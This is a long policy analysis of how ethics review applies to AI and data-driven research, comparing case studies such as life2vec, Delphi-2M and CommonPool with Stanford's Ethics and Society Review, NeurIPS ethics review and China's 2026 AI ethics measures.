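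Danish law generally requires an ethics committee to approve research on registers only if the project also uses human biological material, such as blood samples, or certain genetic data. So no committee had to consider whether the country needed such a model. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, controlled the data instead. It gave the researchers records without names and had them work on its servers. The researchers chose not to release the trained model to the public, which was a sensible precaution, and Lehmann told reporters that insurers should not use it. Fraudsters still exploited the publicity, and the team had to warn people about websites that falsely claimed to offer life2vec's predictions.

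The Delphi-2M project involved two systems of approval. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Artem Shmatko, Moritz Gerstung and colleagues trained a model on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a long-term study of volunteers, to estimate a person's future rates of more than 1,000 diseases. They then tested it, without changing its parameters, on the records of 1.9 million Danes.

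The UK Biobank volunteers whose records helped to develop Delphi-2M had given written consent. The paper's ethics statement cites this consent and the approval that an NHS ethics committee in north-west England had given to UK Biobank as a whole. Researchers who use the biobank can generally rely on that approval, and UK Biobank's own staff decide whether a project fits the biobank's purpose. The Danes whose records were used to test the model had not volunteered, and their records were available on much the same basis as those in life2vec.

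Even the volunteers' consent was very broad. Most joined between 2006 and 2010, years before anyone invented the type of model Delphi-2M uses. They agreed to health research in general and could withdraw, which is more choice than patients had over Foresight. People who volunteer for such studies also tend to be healthier and better off than average, a bias the paper discusses along with others. Delphi-2M does not seem to have caused a public dispute comparable to the one over Foresight, but medConfidential's *Bulletin, 22nd May 2026* (2026) accuses UK Biobank itself of breaking promises to its members and to the NHS.

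### Sexual orientation from photographs

In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University announced a model that they said could infer from a photograph of a person's face whether that person was gay. They had collected about 35,000 pictures of some 15,000 people from a dating website, where users stated whether they were looking for men or women. Stanford's IRB approved the study.

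An IRB could approve this under the usual criteria. The photographs were already online, the researchers did not contact anyone, and the users had already revealed what the model was meant to predict. The serious danger was to other people. Hurley wrote for PRIM&R that critics feared repressive governments would use such a tool where homosexuality is illegal. On the wide reading of the Common Rule, an IRB would have to ignore that harm.

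The model was also less useful than the headlines suggested. Shown one picture each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 81% of the time. Finding gay men in a crowd is much harder, because most men are straight. In the researchers' example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, only 47 of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay actually were, even with five photographs of each man. The model could still do harm, because a police force that arrested all 100 would arrest 47 gay men and 53 straight men.

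Two American gay rights organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, condemned the study within days. The journal that had accepted the paper reviewed its ethics again and published it in 2018. Wang and Kosinski had used widely available software, and they defended the work as a warning that a government or company could already do the same. If that is right, an IRB refusal would have prevented little harm, though the idea would have received less publicity.

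The study also faced a scientific objection. In 2018, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov argued that the model had probably picked up differences in glasses, make-up, beards and camera angle, not the effects of hormones before birth, as Wang and Kosinski had suggested. A reviewer with experience of image models might have raised this before the study began, but only if the IRB had not left scientific method to the journal.

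### Billions of pictures from the web

The largest dataset of the five had the least outside review. DataComp CommonPool, which Samir Gadre and colleagues released in 2023, is a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the public web, meant for training image models. In answer to a standard documentation question about ethics review, the team cited LAION-5B, an earlier collection whose makers had decided that they did not need an IRB because the data were public and they did not interact with anyone. The team added that a conference's ethics reviewers had found no serious problem with LAION-5B, and that it had taken further precautions with CommonPool, including using software to blur faces.

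In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the image dataset LAION-5B contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Its makers then took the dataset offline.

Rachel Hong and colleagues audited about 0.1% of CommonPool, or nearly 13 million images, for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). They found passports, credit cards and driving licences, as well as more than 800 CVs and other job application documents that they could match to real people. They also checked a sample for faces that the blurring software had missed, and estimated that it had missed about 102 million in the whole collection. By then people had downloaded CommonPool more than two million times, so its makers could no longer remove these documents from every copy.

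An IRB would probably have told the CommonPool team that it did not need approval. But the audit required no unusual powers or secret information. The team could have paid someone to do a similar audit on a small sample before the release, and a reviewer could have asked for one without knowing much about machine learning.

### The five cases compared

The table applies the five tests to the public record. Competence is the hardest to judge because none of the bodies that approved these projects has published the questions it asked.

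| | Reach | Competence | Timing | Authority | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Ethics committee approved the programme; only the programme's own committee approved the project | Unknown for the original approval; later advisers asked about AI and future use | Approval before training, outside advice only afterwards | NHS England could pause it, and did | Model stays in NHS England's system |
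| life2vec | No ethics committee needed; statistics office controlled the data | Unknown | Access decided before training | Statistics office could refuse or end access | Team kept the model private |
| Delphi-2M | Biobank's general approval covered the British data | Unknown | Access decided before training | Biobank could refuse access | Participants can withdraw from the biobank |
| Face study | IRB approved it, but probably could not count harm to others | No sign that it questioned the science | Before the study | IRB could refuse | Journal looked again after protests |
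| CommonPool | Team relied on an earlier dataset's reasoning | Software missed many faces and documents | Independent audit two years after release | Nobody could recall the copies | Left to outside researchers |

In these cases, control of the data mattered more than approval by an ethics committee. NHS England could stop Foresight in a day because the records and the model were both on its own system. Stanford's IRB had full power to refuse the face study, but it could not stop others from using the method once Wang and Kosinski had published it. Nobody had comparable control over CommonPool, even on the day it was released.

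The people who raised concerns were also outsiders. GPs' leaders objected to Foresight, gay rights groups objected to the face study, and academics who had no part in CommonPool examined its data. They could do so only because the teams had announced their work or published their data. If a company trains a model on its users' conversations without disclosing it, outsiders have nothing to examine.

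These cases don't show that ethics review usually fails, because projects that go badly wrong are more likely to become known. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training projects go badly wrong. If newspapers report on half of those and 1% of the rest, the public will hear of five bad projects and about ten good ones. About a third of the known projects will be bad, although the true share is 1%.

The minister's list for Foresight's programme contains 71 projects. All went through the same delegated system, and only Foresight was on hold. The others may have been harmless, or nobody may have looked at them closely. There is also no way to count the projects that a committee quietly improved, or that researchers dropped after a difficult question. Reviewers' objections did change the plans for the dental study and the study of the last year of life. These two cases are known only because NHS England publishes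 its advisers' minutes, and most ethics committees do not publish theirs.

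## Trials of ethics review made for AI research

In 2020, two institutions tried ethics reviews designed for AI. Stanford University began withholding certain research grants until applicants had a plan to reduce the risks of their work to society. NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their research, and asked ethics advisers to look at the most worrying papers. Both schemes cover harm from downstream use, most of which IRBs are supposed to exclude under the clause on long-range effects.

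### How Stanford ties ethics review to grant money

Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A* with the founders of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) includes an account of its origin by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein. He traces it to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz about a failed grant application. Satz had remarked that IRBs look at risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. Bernstein reasoned that many AI projects need funding even if they never need IRB review. He and his colleagues took the idea to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university. HAI agreed to release grants only to researchers who had completed the ESR.

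Applicants add a one-page statement to their proposal. The Ethics and Society Review's instructions suggest that they describe each risk, give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and explain how they will apply that principle in this project. For the kidney model, a team might write that the model could miss kidney failure more often in a small minority of patients. The principle might be that a clinical model should work about equally well for every group it serves. The team could then promise to collect more records from that minority and publish the error rate for each group.

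HAI first judges the proposals on academic merit and passes on only those it wants to fund. A panel of professors then reads each proposal with its statement. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* lists seven professors, from fields including computer science, history and biomedical ethics, and two members of staff on the 2021–22 panel. The instructions describe the ESR's role as that of "a coach, not a reviewer". Over one to two weeks, the panel comments on the proposed remedies, asks for missing details and raises risks that the researchers have overlooked. The researchers reply in writing, often with new commitments, and the panel sends HAI its recommendation. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leaders decide.

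Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), gives an example of this coaching. A team building a tool to help doctors make decisions might promise that it will support doctors rather than replace them. The panel could reply that this is only a slogan until the team explains which features will stop doctors from relying on the tool too much.

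The ESR tells applicants to leave out anything an IRB should handle, including the privacy and pay of study participants. This avoids duplicate work, but it may leave some people covered by neither review. For example, no IRB has to protect the patients behind the kidney model's de-identified records, and a team that reads the ESR's instructions quickly may leave the patients' privacy out of its statement too. The same could happen to crowdworkers if the university does not count them as human subjects. The panel can still raise either problem, but only if a member notices it.

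### What the panel found

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. According to The Stanford Daily, the university's student newspaper, the panel asked 16 of the teams to do more work. By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for grants that varied greatly in size and totaled more than $67 million. HAI's letter does not report how many of the later teams had to revise their plans.

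The ESR's staff record which risks come up in each project. HAI's letter gives these figures:

| Risk | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Making existing inequalities worse | 60% |
| Loss of privacy through surveillance and data collection | 45% |
| Errors or malfunctions | 34% |
| Leaving affected communities out of the work | 26% |
| Users misapplying or misreading the tool | 23% |

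These figures count topics that came up in the proposal or in the panel's comments, so they do not show that 80% of the models were biased. The ESR may also have prompted some of these topics, because it gives applicants a list of common risks with sample remedies and tells them to consider each one. Still, misuse came up in most projects, and IRBs would usually have ignored it.

The best-documented case is a project to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While working through the sample risks in the ESR's template, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was not enough for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate,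 and went back to the ESR for more help. As a result, the ESR developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review clearly changed what the researchers did, but HAI's letter does not report whether they changed the tool or restricted access to it.

Another project was to build an AI tool to diagnose certain cancers, and reviewers discussed how insurers might use it to deny claims. This is close to the insurance example, but here reviewers raised the danger before the work began. David Magnus, a bioethicist who helped found the ESR, describes a team developing wearable robots. The team had thought carefully about the people who would test the devices, but not about the privacy of people who would later use them outside the laboratory.

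An earlier experiment suggests that a written statement would achieve much less without this kind of help. Prunkl and colleagues describe how a British research council asked nanoscientists applying for a grant to list the environmental, health and social risks of their work. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who had thought harder about wider effects had brought in specialists from other fields, which is roughly what Stanford's panel provides.

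### What the researchers thought of it

*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluates the scheme's first year through surveys and interviews. Every researcher who answered the survey was willing to submit future projects to the ESR, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. In the interviews, researchers asked for more help with recognising and resolving ethical problems. Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape and was surprised to find so little resistance.

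The survey was small, with about 26 answers, 15 of them positive, judging by the 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%. If each person answered for a different project, about 15 of the year's 41 projects were missing from the results. Researchers who found the review a waste of time may have been less likely to reply.

The unanimous willingness to return is also hard to interpret, because anyone who wanted another HAI grant would have to go through the review again. The 58% is more informative, but people may say an ethics review influenced them because denying it would sound bad, particularly when the scheme's founders are running the survey. The Stanford Daily reports 67% for the teams that had to revise their plans, but there were at most 16 such teams, so the difference from 58% could easily be chance.

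Just over half of the survey's respondents believed that the ESR's focus on ethics had influenced the resulting proposals. Nobody compared these projects with similar ones that had not been through the review, and researchers often change their plans between the application and the start of work anyway. Later writers have sometimes overstated the result. For example, *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on the misuse of language technology, reports that the focus on ethics did influence the proposals.

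### The scheme in 2026

Stanford still runs the review. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals that closed on 18 August 2026, offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and requires a one-page ESR statement. HAI now uses the ESR's recommendation as one of its criteria for choosing winners. Previously, HAI chose the projects first and the panel then helped to improve them. Making the recommendation a criterion may give the panel more influence, but it could also make applicants less frank about the dangers of their work.

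Follow-up still looks weak. Grant holders must send HAI a final report on their findings, impact, future plans and publications within 30 days of the project's end. The call does not require them to show that they kept the promises in their ESR statements. A team could promise to test its model on a small minority, run out of time, and never have to explain why it skipped the test.

The founders hoped that other universities and companies would adopt the scheme. According to The Stanford Daily, researchers outside HAI's grant programme had asked the ESR for advice, its staff had begun to extend it to other areas of engineering and technology, and students in a design course went through a mock review. There is little public sign that any other university had copied the scheme by late 2026, although a small scheme inside a single grant programme could easily go unnoticed.

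One obstacle is the professors' time. Magnus said that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals was very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. HAI therefore suggested in its letter to the NSF that one or two people be added to the panels that already judge grant applications, which might take less time than setting up a separate process. According to Stanford University's page on the scheme, Microsoft's research ethics programme also covers risks to society, by defining "human subjects" broadly. A private company can do this easily if its research does not fall under the Common Rule.

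### How NeurIPS reviews the ethics of a paper

Conference review may reach researchers who never apply to HAI. In March 2018, Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers in computer science should expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do. NeurIPS adopted a version of this idea in 2020, requiring all authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. Those with very theoretical papers could write that this did not apply.

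Technical reviewers at NeurIPS could flag a paper that raised ethical concerns. If its technical reviews were also strong, the paper went to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers went to the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic datasets.

The conference received about 9,500 papers that year, so the advisers saw roughly one in 700. Some of the others may also have been harmful, because a paper reached the advisers only if a machine learning specialist had noticed an ethical problem, and many of these specialists had no training in ethics. The procedure also skipped papers with weak technical reviews. This saved work, since the conference would probably have rejected them anyway, but their authors could publish them elsewhere without hearing an adviser's objections.

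In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, encouraged authors to discuss negative effects in particular, and published ethical guidelines. It also made clear that it could reject a paper on ethical grounds. A technical reviewer who suspects a problem, such as a breach of privacy or mistreatment of participants, now marks the paper for ethics review and explains why. Ethics reviewers then write comments for the authors and the conference organisers. The organisers can accept the paper, ask for changes or, in serious cases, reject it.

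Other conferences followed NeurIPS. *Atomist or holist?*, a paper on how computer scientists and ethicists talk past each other, notes that the computer vision conference CVPR adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022. CVPR "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work but does not require them to.

The image dataset LAION-5B shows how much such a review can miss. Its makers presented it at NeurIPS in 2022, when anyone could already download it. The conference's ethics reviewers gave it a favourable verdict, which the CommonPool team later cited, but they missed the links to images of child sexual abuse that David Thiel reported in 2023. It would be unfair to expect a few volunteers to search billions of images in the time they had to review a paper, but they might have asked whether the makers had compared the images with existing lists of known abuse material.

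Conferences in other areas of computer science had already faced the same difficulty. In a 2015 study of internet censorship, researchers used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which sites were blocked. After long debates, the networking conference SIGCOMM published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical concerns. Prunkl and colleagues take this as evidence that a conference struggles to enforce ethical standards when its community has not agreed on them. The researchers had also run the tests before the conference reviewed the paper, so the review could not protect the people whose browsers they used.

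### What authors wrote about their own work

Impact statements would be more useful if authors frankly discussed the harm their work could do. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) cites two studies from 2021 as evidence that researchers tend to avoid this. In one of them, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited machine learning papers published between 2008 and 2019 and found that only 1% discussed possible negative effects. These papers predate the NeurIPS rule, so the study does not test it, but it does show that authors rarely wrote about harm when nobody required them to.

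The other study, by Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos, examined a sample of the NeurIPS statements from 2020. It found that authors discussed subjects including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. The statements varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. So the rule led many authors to write about subjects almost absent from the earlier papers, although some of what they wrote was vague.

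Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the broader impact statements from all the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020. They concluded that a rule requiring such statements needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more openness about how the conference uses them. In an earlier assessment of the rule, Prunkl and colleagues worried that poor statements could themselves do harm, by giving readers a false sense of security or making ethics look like a box to tick.

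After the change to a checklist, a team that included Nanayakkara studied 231 impact statements from 2021, along with the ethics reviews that NeurIPS had made public. Authors differed in how much they thought they could do to prevent harm and in whom they held responsible for preventing it. A statement that leaves the problem to "users" or "policymakers" doesn't commit its authors to doing anything about it.

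*Scalable Feature Learning on Huge Knowledge Graphs for Downstream Machine Learning* (Lefebvre and Varoquaux, 2025) includes such a statement. The paper presents a faster way to turn huge databases of facts about people, places and organisations into lists of numbers that other models can use. In a short section on broader impacts, Lefebvre and Varoquaux warn that the method may reproduce biases in its data. One of the databases is based on Wikipedia, which under-represents women. They add that they did not measure this bias, that users may find it hard to see in lists of numbers, and that existing techniques might reduce it.

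The statement is honest and names a specific problem, but anyone who builds a hiring tool on these numbers still does not know how biased they are. If the team had applied for a grant under the ESR, the panel could have asked them to measure the bias before the work began. A conference reviewer could ask for this too, but authors usually have only a few weeks to answer reviews and may have moved on to another project by then.

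### Why so many papers can skip the question on committee approval

The NeurIPS checklist covers ethics committees. Authors must state whether the paper describes the risks to study participants, whether they told the participants about those risks, and whether they obtained approval from an IRB or its equivalent. They can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", where "not applicable" means that the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects.

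Most training projects that use existing data fit this description. Nobody recruited the people in a web scrape or a hospital database for the study, and the team may not have paid anyone to label the data. Lefebvre and Varoquaux's method learns from databases that describe many real people, but the two researchers did not need to interact with any of them. A team that trained a model on a million de-identified patient records could give the same answer. *Thorny Roses* notes that committees typically review machine learning projects only if they involve annotators or human subjects, so the checklist follows ordinary practice.

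"Not applicable" is therefore often the correct answer. It means only that the project had no participants in the checklist's sense. Authors can give this answer without a committee having examined the data and found them safe, so it is not evidence of low risk. The answer also depends on how the authors interpret "human subjects", and interpretations vary between American universities.

Other parts of the checklist partly fill the gap. In the 2021 version, authors reported whether they had discussed the consent of people whose data they used and whether the data contained personally identifiable information. Authors must also consider negative effects on society and the safeguards on any risky model or dataset they release. But the answers are self-reported. A "no" with a good explanation is acceptable, and NeurIPS does not normally inspect the data.

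### Before the money and after the model

To see how the two schemes differ in practice, suppose the university team that wants to predict deaths from national health records applies to HAI for a grant. The ESR panel sees the plan before the team trains anything. It can point out that life insurers would want the model, and ask the team to keep the parameters on its own server. The team loses very little by agreeing at this stage, and HAI can withhold the grant until it does.

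If the same team goes to NeurIPS first, the ethics reviewers see a finished model. They know more than the panel could have, since the paper reports how accurate the model is and perhaps how well it works for different groups. But the team has already spent the money and may have put the parameters online, because NeurIPS lets authors post their papers before the conference. Even if the organisers reject the paper, they cannot recall the model, and the team can publish elsewhere.

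So the ESR comes at a better time to change a project, but NeurIPS review comes when more of the facts are known. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) describes an attempt to combine the two. In May 2021, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group whose members include large technology companies, recommended that researchers consider downstream consequences early in a project and disclose the risks when they publish.

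Both schemes have authority only over researchers who need what they offer. A team with other funding can do without Stanford's $75,000 grant. A company that pays for its own training and keeps the details secret needs neither the grant nor NeurIPS, although China requires many such companies to have their own ethics committees. Stanford's results come entirely from academics at one wealthy university who wanted grants from an institute devoted to human-centred AI, and they may be unusually willing to talk about ethics. Companies do submit papers to NeurIPS, but only about work they have chosen to publish.

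HAI could run a randomized trial of the ESR by giving half of its applicants, chosen at random, the full review and the other half only the template. Outside experts who did not know which teams had met the panel could then compare the finished projects. If 20% of the teams without a panel and 40% of the teams with one made a worthwhile change to their data, tests or release plans, the trial would need about 160 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The ESR had reviewed about that many by November 2024.

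Measuring whether review prevents harm would be much harder. If one project in 100 goes badly wrong without review, and review cuts that to one in 200, a similar trial would need more than 9,000 projects, and someone would have to follow all of them for years after release.

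## China's requirement that AI developers have ethics committees

A Chinese company that trains a model with its own money may need an ethics committee's approval before it starts, which the Common Rule would not require of an American company. In spring 2026, ten Chinese government bodies issued trial measures on AI ethics review. The measures cover companies, universities, hospitals and research institutes, and require committees to consider a system's expected uses as well as its data.

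### From the 2023 measures to the 2026 text

China had already extended ethics review to companies in 2023, through general measures for all of science and technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). From 1 December 2023, researchers needed approval for work with human participants, personal data or laboratory animals, and for other work that might endanger health, the environment or public order. An organisation in the life sciences, medicine or AI had to set up an ethics committee if its research involved "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the measures did not define.

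The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of separate AI rules in August 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of technology rules, says the final version was adopted on 20 March 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the ministry announced it on 3 April. The other nine bodies include the science ministry, the National Health Commission, the central bank and the internet regulator. The measures took effect immediately, and the 2023 rules still apply to anything the new ones do not cover.

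The draft, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required a committee only from organisations with "the necessary prerequisites". The final text drops this condition but requires organisations to set up committees in line with the 2023 measures, so a company could still argue that its research is not sensitive enough to need one. Unlike the draft, the final text also makes privacy a separate criterion.

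The final text also narrowed the review. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of a technology's "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final text mentions only the risks of its expected application. The team behind the mortality model would have had to consider who might misuse it, most obviously life insurers, but now might write only about doctors. A committee could still ask about insurers, because it has to weigh the project's risks against its benefits and the Chinese measures have no clause excluding long-range effects.

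### What the committee examines

Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a translation of the measures' final text. The measures apply to AI research and development in China that could raise ethical problems for people's dignity, lives or health, for public order, or for the environment and sustainable development. They can cover a project that has no human subjects in the American sense, and they don't exempt public or de-identified data. The team that scrapes billions of web pages and the team that builds the kidney model might both have to apply for ethics review.

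But under the 2023 measures, the organisation itself decides whether a project may pose such risks, following a method that its committee has written. A company that sees no risk in its project may never send the committee an application.

If the project needs review, its leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and a written promise to follow the rules. The plan must describe the source of funding, the algorithm, the source of the data and how the team will get the data, the tests, the planned products, and the fields and groups of people the products are meant for. The risk assessment must include ways to monitor and prevent harm and a plan for emergencies. An application to an American IRB for a project that uses existing data would rarely cover half of this.

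Under the 2023 measures, the committee must have at least seven members, including some from other organisations. The 2026 text also requires experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must vote for a decision, so a project needs four votes if five members attend. Outside advisers may speak but not vote. The company must provide staff, offices and money, and take "effective measures" to keep the committee independent.

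A small company without a suitable committee can send its project to a service centre, a specialist body that local authorities may set up within an existing organisation. The committee or centre then applies six criteria, shown here with questions that a member might ask about a chatbot:

| Criterion | What the committee considers | A possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value, and the balance of risk and benefit | Will lonely users come to depend on it? |
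| Fairness | Choice of training data, and measures against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" | Does it work as well in Tibetan or Uyghur as in Mandarin? |
| Controllability | Behaviour in unusual conditions, users' ability to intervene, and plans for monitoring and emergencies | What happens when users try to get round its safeguards? |
| Transparency | Disclosure of purpose, workings and risks | Will the company tell users that it trains on their conversations? |
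| Accountability | Records of data and models at each stage, and staff qualifications | Can engineers trace a dangerous answer to a change in the data? |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data from collection to use | Can the model repeat what a user told it? |

"Algorithmic exploitation" usually means software that puts undue pressure on workers, such as an app that sets impossible delivery times for couriers. None of the criteria mentions the people who label the training data. The 2023 measures require a committee to check these workers' pay and consent if it treats them as research participants, but a company could just as easily describe them as contractors.

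The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again. It can extend this period in complicated cases. An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the risk is no higher than in daily life, two members can review the project without a meeting, but it goes to a meeting if they disagree or either has doubts.

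After approval, the project leader must report any change in the risks. The committee reviews the project again, generally at least every 12 months, and can suspend or end it. American IRBs ordinarily stop their yearly reviews once only data analysis remains, but the Chinese measures have no such cut-off.

### The second review and its waiver

Some projects need a second review by outside experts. The 2023 measures had a list of seven such kinds of research, including experiments that alter human embryos. The 2026 measures keep the three that concern AI, with small changes of wording:

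- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

After an organisation's own committee approves a listed project, the organisation applies for the second review. Companies owned by the central government apply to the relevant ministry, while most others apply to their province. The ministry or province appoints at least five specialists in the field, and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. Nobody from the original committee may take part. The ministry or province may also delegate the work to a service centre, but not to one that carried out the first review.

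These experts decide whether the first committee followed the rules and assessed the risks reasonably, rather than reviewing the project from the beginning. They take into account "the requirements of technology development" and the state of Chinese science. Two-thirds of them must agree on whether to approve the project. They have 30 days to reply, and the first committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. Listed projects get a follow-up review at least every six months.

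Article 26 allows an organisation to skip the second review if the project already falls under another system of registration, filing or approval that covers ethics. It mentions the rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, sound and images). The corresponding 2023 article named only administrative approval as an example. Filing is usually less demanding than approval, because a company may only have to give the regulator information.

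In its official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (工业和信息化部, 2026), the ministry defends the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies. This is reasonable if the other regulator examines the same risks while the company can still change its plans, but Article 26 does not require the other regulator's review to cover those risks or to happen that early.

### A company that trains a chatbot

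Suppose a private company in Hangzhou plans a general-purpose chatbot. It will train the model on scraped web pages and its users' conversations, and pay raters to compare answers. A chatbot that gives medical advice or discusses the news may affect health and public order, so the company should apply to its committee for review, regardless of how much computing power the training needs.

The committee approves the plan within 30 days. Millions of people will ask the chatbot about politics and current events, so it very probably counts as a model that can influence public opinion, and the province's experts then have another 30 days to review the plan. The two reviews would take up to about 60 days, plus time to prepare the papers and make any changes. This is short compared with the time it takes to plan a large model and get the computing power for it.

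The company might be able to avoid the second review. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, explains that providers of recommendation and deep synthesis services must file their algorithms if the services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. This ability is also what puts the chatbot on the list for a second review, so the chatbot falls under a filing system that may exempt it from that review. The filing rules also require providers to have their own ethics review system, and the company could argue that this satisfies Article 26. The measures do not specify who decides whether it does.

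If the argument succeeds, no outsider has to examine the plan before training. The filing rules apply to services, and the 2023 rules on generative AI exclude models that a company has not offered to the public in China. The internet regulator would therefore probably not see the chatbot until the company was ready to launch it. The regulator could then test the chatbot's answers, which nobody can do with a plan. But the company would already have used its customers' conversations and spent its money, and would be reluctant to start again with different data.

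According to Geopolitechs, the two systems are more closely linked, because companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. The articles it translates do not contain this requirement, so if it exists, it must come from somewhere else. Such a rule would at least let the regulator confirm that the ethics review had taken place.

It is also unclear how many applications the company needs to submit, because the measures refer to "activities", which could mean a single training run or a whole series of models. If the company treats each new version as a minor change to an approved plan, two committee members can review it under the simplified procedure. This makes sense for a small correction, but much less sense for a model trained on ten times as much data.

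### The first eight months

The government began to test the system soon after it issued the measures. A pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. Each participating province was to nominate one or two cities, which would help write standards and build a database of risks. Provincial authorities were to conduct at least three expert reviews. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the pilot would start in regions with national AI pilot zones, and mentions algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the reasons for it.

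*工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (姜, 2026) reports that the ministry told a press conference on 26 August that it was organising AI ethics reviews in several cities, but gives no number of reviews. Some companies have set up committees. *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (澎湃新闻, 2026) covers one set up in June at Soul, a social networking app. Companies have good commercial reasons to announce a new committee, and the announcement does not show whether Soul's committee has ever delayed a product.

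There is very little other evidence of how the measures work. By early December 2026, the government appeared not to have published how many committees had registered under them, or how many projects had been approved, refused or excused from a second review. The pilot had ended only days before, so its results may still appear. They will need careful reading, because cities report on their own work and the best performers can receive public recognition and funding. Even three expert reviews for every province would be too few to show how often experts overrule a company's committee.

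Chinese commentators have mostly discussed how to put the principles into practice. In Zhu (2026), *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in the industry, called for measurable technical indicators, and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University argued that the rules should tolerate failure so that AI can grow into a major industry. Seven months later, at the founding of a national society for the ethics of science and technology, the economist Jiang Xiaojuan similarly said that people agree on the principles but lack concrete standards for measuring whether anyone has met them (刘, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*).

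### How the scheme does on the five tests

The main strength of China's measures is their broad scope. They cover private companies, public data and models with no human subjects, and committees must consider future users as well as the people in the data. Under these rules, CommonPool's makers could not have relied on the argument that their pictures were public and they had contacted nobody. The main weakness is that the developer decides whether its project is risky enough to need review.

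The measures also require more expertise than the Common Rule, which does not require a board to include anyone who understands AI. But including an expert does not guarantee a good review. 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, quotes Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist in Guangzhou, who says that Chinese ethics committees vary in ability and that researchers should not comply only on paper. He was talking about medical committees. Committees at AI companies are much newer, so they may well have the same problem.

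Committee members have to judge whether a team chose its training data reasonably, which is harder without measurable standards. The measures do not specify, for example, how much worse a model may perform for a minority. Guidance for particular fields may help. 刘 (2026), in *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, describes national guidelines from August 2026 for research on AI that reads medical images. They set out when researchers may do without patients' consent, and call for checks for bias during collection, labelling, training and evaluation, as well as tests on different machines, in different hospitals and with different groups of patients. A committee could ask a team for the results of such tests, which is more useful than asking whether its model is fair.

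The first review is well timed because it happens before the team trains the model. Follow-up is more demanding than in the United States, but reviews can be twelve months apart, or six for listed projects. In either case, a company could finish a three-month training run and release the model before the next scheduled review. The project leader must report new risks between reviews, so the committee depends on the company to learn of changes. The measures do not make clear what happens when someone else downloads the finished model and retrains it.

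The committee has formal authority, because a company that goes ahead without its approval breaks the rules. But the company chooses most of the members and pays for the committee's work. American universities and hospitals also run their own IRBs, but a hospital can survive losing one drug trial more easily than a young AI company can survive losing its main model. Committee members who work for the company would need unusual courage to refuse approval. Outside members and a second review could protect them from pressure, which makes the waiver very important.

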